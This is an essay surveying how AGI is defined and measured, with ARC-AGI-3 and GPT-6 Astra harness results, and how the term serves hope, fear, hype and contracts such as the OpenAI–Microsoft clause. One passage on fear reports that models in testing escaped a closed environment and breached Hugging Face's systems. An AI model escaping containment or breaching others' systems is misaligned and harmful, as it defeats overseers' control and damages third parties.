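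The scale also has only two grades of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection to this. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five grades, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Five grades fit the evidence that generality is continuous, but they give evaluators more boundaries to argue about.

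In March 2026, another DeepMind team started work on the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Evaluators would give the same private tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. They would report the machine's percentile on each faculty, without combining the results into one score. So far Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical machines, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

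A machine that scores even slightly above the human median on all ten faculties would be a better all-rounder than most people, so describing it as matching at least half of the sample understates its performance. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair correlated at 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven.

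### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives machines a total score. It compares them with a single well-educated adult, not with the combined skills of all such adults. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among smaller skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, a system can earn 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. One sample question asks whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in the can she is buying are mouldy. The evaluator adds up the points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

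| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date, but they illustrate jagged capabilities, where a system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap. For example, a programmer can paste a whole project into the model's prompt, so that it seems to remember the work. This takes a lot of computation, and it fails on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

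*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, praises this one for fixing its ten abilities in advance, which prevents anyone from quietly dropping those that a favoured system lacks. But the definition leaves unclear whether a system passes if it succeeds only when prompted. It also requires a system to cover ten areas, but not to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

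Human tests may also lose their construct validity when machines take them, meaning they may no longer measure what they are supposed to. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history quiz. It measures a person's memory, but if a machine can search the internet, the quiz measures how well the machine searches. Among people, a good score on one test is a fair sign of ability on others, as research on the g factor found. A psychologist would not expect a person as good at mathematics as GPT-5 to forget every conversation, as GPT-5 does.

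### How the averaging decides the verdict

A system that scores 60 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of (9 × 60 + 0)/10 = 54. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. A system that scores 54 on every ability has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is also 54.

The ordinary average makes sense if a strength can make up for a weakness, but the geometric mean makes more sense if each ability is indispensable to the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead, since a machine could score 90 and still be badly impaired because it could not store new memories. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for a similar reason. A system that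 scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage gains 9 points towards AGI from its speed, yet Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more heavily. Fourati's coherence-based score is the average of M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1.

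| Model | Original total | Geometric mean | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 57 (Fourati gives 58) | 16 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored above 50% under the original method but below 25% under Fourati's. A hypothetical machine with perfect marks on everything except memory storage would fall from 90% to just under 40%.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since one of its ten scores is 0. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces each 0 with a tiny positive number to prevent this. The choice of number greatly affects the result. For the system with nine scores of 60, replacing the 0 with a ten-thousandth of a percent gives a geometric mean of about 16, while replacing it with a ten-billionth of a percent gives about 4, even though no memory test could distinguish between those two replacement scores.

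The formula is also very sensitive to small improvements from zero. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose only change is that its memory storage score rises from 0 to 30. That would add 3 points to the ordinary average but raise the geometric mean from 16 to about 54. The formula would produce the same jump for any ability that started at zero, so the jump doesn't show whether a little memory would transform the machine.

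Fourati supports the stricter score by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. Two versions of the model solved about 10% and 18% of the puzzles. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a weighted combination of ten abilities are on different scales, so there is no reason to expect the numbers to match, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

A harder problem for strict averaging is that the result depends on how finely evaluators divide the abilities. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes a 0 for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati applies a geometric mean inside that ability, the reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every skill counts equally. With a fine enough division, every machine and every person would have a 0 somewhere. Many profoundly deaf people would score close to 0 on auditory processing, but that is no reason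 to doubt their general intelligence. Before they choose an average, evaluators need an argument about which abilities a general system can't do without.

### Learning speed and the ARC tests

Chollet's definition rates how efficiently a system learns, so it gives no credit for knowledge itself. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, the definition also accounts for "generalization difficulty", or how far the new tasks differ from the system's experience. For example, suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, but one learns from a hundred games and the other from ten million. A skill test would give them the same score, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

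The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this with puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and together they solved them all. For ARC-AGI-2, two to ten members of the general public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. People can therefore solve 100% of the puzzles in the sense that somebody solved each one. A puzzle could qualify even if eight out of ten people failed it, so 100% is well above what a typical person would score.

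ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The testers count actions as well as wins, since a player who learns faster needs fewer actions. They tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it.

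Scores have risen quickly. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These results surprised the blogger ddxgz, who wrote *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

The score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports the results at different levels of reasoning effort.

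| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. People still compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated the improvement. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

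ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

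In this case, 99.9% seems the fairer figure to compare with people. Human players kept their train of thought between moves, and OpenAI's features mainly let the model do the same. A third set-up that ARC Prize tried was more like giving the model a calculator, since it let Astra write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and tools to predict guards' movements, while the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

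With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. The action count covers only what a player does inside the game, while Chollet's definition also accounts for everything learned beforehand. Nobody has a common unit for comparing what Astra learned in training with what people learned growing up.

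ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people learn to do has neither.

### The declarations of September 2026

Within days of Astra's launch, Huang and Brockman claimed that AGI had arrived. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" as a claim about history. The first smartphone began an era without having every feature of later phones, and Astra might do the same. People can judge such a claim only in retrospect, so no test result from 2026 could refute it. Huang had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity is decent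 evidence that a product is useful, but not that it is generally intelligent, since narrow products such as chess programs and satellite navigation are also popular.

Since neither man had named a test, AGI Society measured Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which it has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game, the Society relied on results from earlier GPT models. It found that no one had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

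The results it did collect were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are the share of each test that Astra completed, whereas DeepMind's levels are based on the share of skilled people that a system outperforms. Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, may well be more than any individual person could score, while a higher percentage on a test of routine computer work could still be below that of an ordinary office worker.

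AGI Society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The result bears on what OpenAI's models can do together, but it isn't evidence that Astra alone is general.

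One test on the Society's list would have allowed a clear verdict. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on any eight would be strong evidence of generality. They chose the tasks and the threshold before anyone knew the results, which makes it much harder to adjust the standard to suit a particular machine, though someone could object to either choice.

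### Whether the human yardstick is circular

Goldfeder and colleagues object to all such comparisons with people. In their view, researchers define generality in human terms and then hold up human beings as the model of it. The argument has three steps:

1. A system is general if it can do the things that people can do.
2. People can do the things that people can do.
3. Therefore people are general.

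If generality is defined in terms of human abilities, people count as general whatever they can do, so calling them general gives no information about them. Octopuses would also be general if they defined the term by octopus abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that people find this mistake attractive because it flatters them.

Critics of the human standard also think it makes the goal too narrow, because it leaves out the many useful tasks that people can't do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers, and that they would have to expand their list of faculties to include these abilities. Learning to predict earthquakes would not raise a machine's ten-ability score. DeepMind's levels include such skills only at the top, where Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might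 decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the usual defence of the human standard, that people are "the only existing example of general intelligence". People are a reasonable starting point because they have an unusually wide range of skills. However, we can't tell from a single example which of its features are essential. Someone who had only seen pigeons fly might think feathers were necessary for flight. The ten-ability score includes a few items that seem similarly inessential to general intelligence, such as a point for handling a mouse quickly, with drawing circles as the sample task.

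Another defence is that people are a convenient standard for measuring machines, even if they are not the model of generality, because they do the jobs, sit the exams and run the institutions that the machines will affect. James Watt similarly rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers already used horses, without implying that horses were perfect engines.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thinks the human level is a natural place for a cut-off, though he accepts that any cut-off is ultimately arbitrary because generality and capability are both continuous. Below that level, AI remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas a machine that could do almost everything a person can might act more like an additional worker.

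The second defence answers the charge of circularity. Even if it is empty to say that people are general, the claim that a machine can do nearly everything a person can do could turn out to be false. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Their point is fair when the goal is to find the best possible move, but a tournament organiser still needs human ratings, and an employer choosing between a machine and a person needs to know how the two compare.

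Horsepower is a better measure than "human level" in that it describes a single quantity. A machine with uneven abilities passes people on different tasks at different times, so there may be no date on which it reaches human level overall. Comparisons with people are most useful when they specify the task and which people, such as experienced bookkeepers closing a month's accounts.

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

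In February 2026, before Astra existed, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already have general intelligence. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can recognise clear cases without one, since people plainly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

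Chen and colleagues argue mainly that it is fair to judge machines by the standard we use for people. We judge whether other people understand things from their conversation, behaviour and success at solving problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues argue that current models do better than we require of any individual person, and they answer several objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. To the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year.

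The chess example conflicts with Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency of learning, with skill only its product. By that definition, the player who needed one year is the more intelligent. Chen and colleagues could accept every ARC result and still disagree with Chollet about what ARC measures.

They also assume that people have general intelligence. They call the view that people lack it coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes in the comments on Daily Nous. Yet LeCun had publicly defended that view only two months earlier. The assumption is reasonable if "general" just means as broad as a person. But then the article can show only that models resemble people in breadth, and it doesn't answer someone who denies that people are general.

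Another commenter, Daniel Story, objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities yet dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric. They say that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story replies that such an alien might be intelligent but would lack some human cognitive abilities, such as controlling movement, so it might fail their own definition. Chen and colleagues could exclude movement from the list of cognitive tasks, as DeepMind and Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they would then need to justify their choice of which human abilities count without appealing to what current models can do.

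In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models are not equally mysterious. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no alternative to explaining that behaviour by intelligence. Engineers built language models to predict tokens (words or parts of words), and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without invoking intelligence. On this view, to establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

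No machine could meet that condition, because a computer's program and hardware account for everything it does, however clever the result. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a brain produces a proof, the condition would also imply that mathematicians are unintelligent, even though the neuroscientists would only have explained how mathematicians think. "It predicts the next word" describes the task a model trained on but doesn't explain how the model manages to predict the next line of a correct proof.

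In another comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. Our usual way of judging intelligence relies on background knowledge. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that the shop is full of convincing imitations. Similarly, good answers are evidence of a human mind when they come from a person, but a machine might produce them in some other way. In principle, a gigantic table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could hold a conversation without any intelligence.

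Nobody could build that table, and language models answer questions that appear nowhere in their training data. But Maudlin's point about background knowledge also applies to ordinary tests. When a person passes a law exam, we can safely assume they will remember a client from one week to the next. GPT-5's scores show that the same assumption fails for a machine. Chen and colleagues are right that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence, but we have good reason to, because we already know how human abilities go together. Evaluators have to test a machine for abilities they could take for granted in a person.

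### A definition that moves with the economy

Economic definitions avoid many of these arguments about minds. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, tries to give the best one he can. An AGI would do a large majority, say 90%, of the economically important tasks that don't require physical work. It would need only a simple instruction or a single example, and would match an average professional on quality, speed and cost. Togelius, a computer scientist who has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks even this version is "irredeemably broken".

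Togelius argues that the list of important tasks depends on the technology of the day. Monks once copied books by hand, which was skilled intellectual work until printing replaced it. Computers took over spellchecking and typesetting. Each time, people moved to other work, much of which nobody had foreseen. He concludes that the economic definition of AGI, taken literally, has already been satisfied several times.

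That conclusion goes too far, because the printing press took over one important task, and no single machine has ever done 90% of the intellectual work of its time. But a machine could lose its status as an AGI by succeeding, without any change in what it can do. If a machine did tasks worth 90% of today's office wages, competition could drive the price of those tasks close to zero. People would then earn their living from the remaining 10% and from jobs that don't exist yet. Judged by this new list of paid tasks, the machine might do very little economically important work.

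Togelius considers two ways to repair the definition. One is to fix the date, so that AGI means a system that can do 90% of the tasks that were valuable in January 2025. He grants that this defines something, but he expected such a widely discussed concept to last longer. The other is to include every task that becomes valuable after the system arrives. He rejects this definition as untestable, because nobody could confirm that a system was an AGI without waiting decades to see what work people invented.

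The fixed date is a better solution than he acknowledges. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because what people buy changes. They price a fixed basket of goods, publish its date and replace it from time to time. Researchers could do the same with a basket of tasks from 2025, and track how much of it machines can do at a professional standard. Employers and governments would learn something definite about the work in the basket. But this would not test whether the same machine could learn a job nobody had thought of in 2025, which is the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

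## Emotional and promotional purposes of the concept

AGI has no agreed definition and no accepted test, yet companies, governments and newspapers use the term constantly. Critics argue that the idea flatters people, gives them hope, frightens them and helps raise money, and that any of these effects could keep it in use even if it were useless for research.

### Self-flattery

Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that people equate human intelligence with general intelligence because of an "urge for self-flattery", and because they find it hard to imagine their own limits. If general intelligence is the highest kind and humans are the model for it, the concept is flattering to humans. People seldom look hard for faults in flattering ideas, so this one could survive criticism that would lead them to abandon a less pleasant idea.

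Goldfeder and colleagues give no evidence for this suspicion, but their case doesn't depend on it, because they argue separately that human-based definitions of generality are circular.

The history of the term also counts against the suspicion, because Pennachin, Goertzel and Legg promoted the concept while holding a rather unflattering view of how general the human mind is. Self-flattery might still explain why the idea appeals to a wider public. If so, people who most want humans to be special should also be the keenest on the concept, which a psychologist could test by measuring both attitudes.

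### Hope

People promoting a narrow system can only promise that it will solve its own problem, while a machine that could do any mental work might solve whatever problem the listener cares about most. Demis Hassabis has said that AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new energy sources. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, has said that people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change.

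In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they regard such promises as a way to avoid accountability. They also see a religious side to the concept. Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at the office when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and some believers expect something like a benevolent robot god if people give it the right values.

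Hanna and Bender recommend a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, which traces the hope to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that this helps explain why so many people treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. They also make an independent engineering argument that nobody can properly test the safety of a system with no defined purpose.

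The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments," and the size of the promised payoff could give it that effect. Suppose someone values AGI at $1,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of getting it is then worth $1 billion on paper, and anyone who opposes a billion-dollar grant has to show that the chance is even smaller, which hardly any evidence could do. But the same arithmetic would support every rival route to AGI, and any other project with a large enough promised payoff, so a funder can't use it to choose among them.

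Some of the hopes for AGI are better supported than they were in 2025. Hanna and Bender scorned the idea that a program good at predicting words could do science, but GPT-6 Astra has since helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Much of the work of addressing climate change, however, is reaching political agreement, as the AI Now Institute points out, and progress on prime numbers is no evidence that a machine could achieve that.

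### Fear

Fear, like hope, can keep attention on the concept, because the word "general" describes what frightens people about being replaced. If a machine can do only one job, the people who do that job can move to another, but a machine that can do most mental work also threatens the jobs they would move to.

The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of human extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In its view, they portray flawed systems as all-powerful, which makes the systems seem worth buying and encourages an arms race with China. OpenAI appealed to both hope and fear when it announced its founding in 2015. It said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

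A fear can be useful to a company and also be correct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from a closed environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models didn't have to be all-powerful to do this. OpenAI later delayed Astra's release to add safety testing, which would be surprising if the company regarded danger only as advertising. The delay could also be promotional, since a product considered too dangerous to release attracts publicity. But if both hurrying and delaying count as promotion, no behaviour could count as evidence against the claim that companies treat danger only as advertising.

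Astra was delayed because OpenAI had found that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The company could test for that specific ability without deciding whether Astra was an AGI.

### The theory of deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves's *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) combines hope, fear and money in one theory of "deep hype". Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Because these promises are hard to check, the excitement can last for decades, whereas ordinary hype gathers around a product for a short time and often ends in disappointment.

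The study examines statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, and sorts what they leave uncertain into nine areas. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that promoters fill these gaps with stories, the stories attract investment, and the investment makes the stories more believable. Vagueness also helps promoters recover from failure, because a company that promises AGI can choose another application if the first one fails. A company that promises a new form of insulin has only one application, and everyone can see if it fails.

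This explains well how a vague promise could survive, but the evidence for it is limited. Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, and used ChatGPT to help find some of the material. The statements illustrate a pattern without showing how common it is. The study also wrongly places the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI development six days after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate in May 2023. The Institute's letter came out in March, so Altman's testimony can't have prompted it.

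A larger problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI isn't technically feasible, and calls it a fiction partly for that reason. Investors also tell hopeful stories about technologies that later work. The study doesn't compare AGI with any of those, so it can't show that deep hype is a sign of a hopeless project.

Several of the forecasts it quotes also have dates. In 2011 Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2024 Dario Amodei said it could come as early as 2026. These forecasts are still hard to check because people disagree about what would have to happen for them to come true, so a forecaster can claim success or ask for more time.

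None of this is direct evidence about what motivates researchers. A chief executive's speech to investors shows what the executive thinks will persuade them, but the engineers may work there for the salary, the mathematics or their clever colleagues. Interviews or confidential surveys would be better evidence, particularly if they included a question about which projects researchers would drop if people stopped talking about AGI.

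### Money and political support

The possible market for a machine that could do most paid work is most of what the world spends on wages, far more than the market for a narrow product. That makes a huge investment look reasonable even if success is unlikely. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at the time the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, the stated purposes of the round included AGI research. The AI Now Institute says that the promise of AGI favours companies that already control large amounts of data and computing power, because those companies say that AGI will come from using more of both.

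Politicians also respond to the promise of AGI. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside him and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that a golden age was beginning. Hanna and Bender think such promises also helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed that year.

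Promoters made similar appeals before the term AGI existed. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute says the programme's supporters promised new military abilities and business opportunities, and warned that Japan might dominate the field. The programme failed to meet even its own goals. The Institute sees this as a warning about AGI. It also suggests that dropping the term would do little to stop such appeals, since Reagan's officials made them without it.

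### The $100 billion definition

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the clearest example of AGI being defined for financial reasons. In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing but didn't want to focus on building a product, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). So it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, this condition was meant to prevent Microsoft from misusing AGI.

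OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which left room for legal dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The contract also used the charter's wording, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*.

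The $100 billion test makes sense as a commercial term. Investors could hope to receive that amount, so the test protected Microsoft from losing the technology before OpenAI could pay them in full. But the test wasn't easy to apply, because it required a forecast of whether a system could earn $100 billion, in a year when OpenAI was expected to lose about $5 billion. The two companies would also have had opposing incentives when making that forecast.

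In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the procedure were unchanged.

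Two months later they abandoned both. Under the new terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The companies wanted a simpler and more predictable agreement, and they got one by replacing AGI with dates and a payment cap. This is good evidence that AGI makes a poor contractual trigger, but much weaker evidence about whether the concept helps scientists choose experiments.

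### Executives drop the term and pick it up again

Executives were backing away from the term while lawyers were still working with its definition. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term." Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* collects other examples. Marc Benioff of Salesforce called AGI marketing "hypnosis," and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the term outdated. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AGI as defined in his company's contract would not arrive soon. He may have been right, but Microsoft also stood to lose its rights if AGI arrived.

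Gizmodo suspected that the companies were retreating because large language models could not reach the goal. In September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era," though he did not present this as a formal finding. When asked whether OpenAI was declaring AGI, he said that contracts no longer depended on the term and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

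Tech Trenches, a commentary site, points out that Brockman spoke 129 days after the new agreement with Microsoft, and argues that OpenAI's use of the term depends on money. The timing is suggestive, but it would fit almost any financial explanation. Under the old terms, according to the same site, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have stopped once it was judged to have reached AGI. A company that cared only about those payments should have claimed AGI before April, when doing so could have ended them. But the new agreement let OpenAI use the term in its publicity without having to convince a panel. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Astra was much better than any model OpenAI had released before April.

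In November 2026, a clip spread online in which Altman seemed to announce that OpenAI had achieved AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, explains that the clip left out the interviewer's question, which was whether OpenAI's AI could now improve itself. Altman replied that this was like AGI, in that nobody could draw a clear line between not having it and having it. He added that OpenAI's models were speeding up work on their successors, but were "absolutely not" designing them without human supervision. His answer was consistent with his earlier complaint that the term isn't very useful, but the clip spread because a sudden arrival of AGI makes a better story than a gradual one.

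### Emotion as a reason for denial

People who think that AGI has already arrived accuse their opponents of being emotional too. Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the Nature article that made that case, says the topic is emotionally charged because it challenges "human exceptionalism," the belief that people are uniquely intelligent. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that he places AI in a series of blows to human pride. Copernicus moved people from the centre of the universe, Darwin took away their privileged place in nature, and now they may have to share intelligence with machines.

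Alan Turing described a similar reaction in 1950, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection. People who raise it hope and believe that machines cannot think, because the consequences would be too dreadful if they could. Turing did not consider the objection worth refuting and suggested that these people needed consolation instead. He thought the feeling was probably strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking most.

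Pride could sustain denial much as it could sustain the concept of AGI. Each time a machine passed a test, someone who needed people to be unique could decide that the test had never measured real intelligence. But Belkin offers no study to support this remark, and Goldfeder and colleagues offer none for their suspicion. Belkin's remark also doesn't fit some of the best-known sceptics. Yann LeCun and Alison Gopnik deny that even people have general intelligence, a position that doesn't defend human uniqueness.

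Both sides therefore use human pride to explain their opponents' mistakes. Pride supposedly leads some people to treat the human mind as the model of general intelligence, and others to deny that a machine could have such a mind. It may have both effects, even in the same person, but since it can produce either belief, we can't use it to judge which is true.

Companies can also have financial reasons to describe AGI as close or distant. Belkin and his colleagues complain that industry leaders often set the standard for AGI by what would be profitable, and so demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries that nobody expects of an individual person. The $100 billion test, a standard of that sort, gave Microsoft a reason to say that AGI was still far away, while start-ups looking for investors had a reason to say that it was close.

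### What motives can and cannot show

Researchers can judge a concept of general intelligence by whether it leads to good experiments and correct predictions, whatever first attracted people to it. Kepler earned part of his living by casting horoscopes, and his patrons' belief in astrology helped pay for his astronomy. This doesn't count against his laws of planetary motion, because astronomers can check them against observations of the planets.

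Motives matter when people have to rely on someone's word. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model deserves to be called AGI, and that its maker would announce AGI nine times out of ten if it did. If the maker would also announce it six times out of ten when the model didn't deserve the name, the announcement should raise your estimate only to 27%. If the announcement came from someone who would make that mistake only one time in ten, it should raise your estimate to 69%. A motive to exaggerate makes the announcement weaker evidence, but not worthless. It wouldn't weaken the evidence from a test that the maker can't influence.

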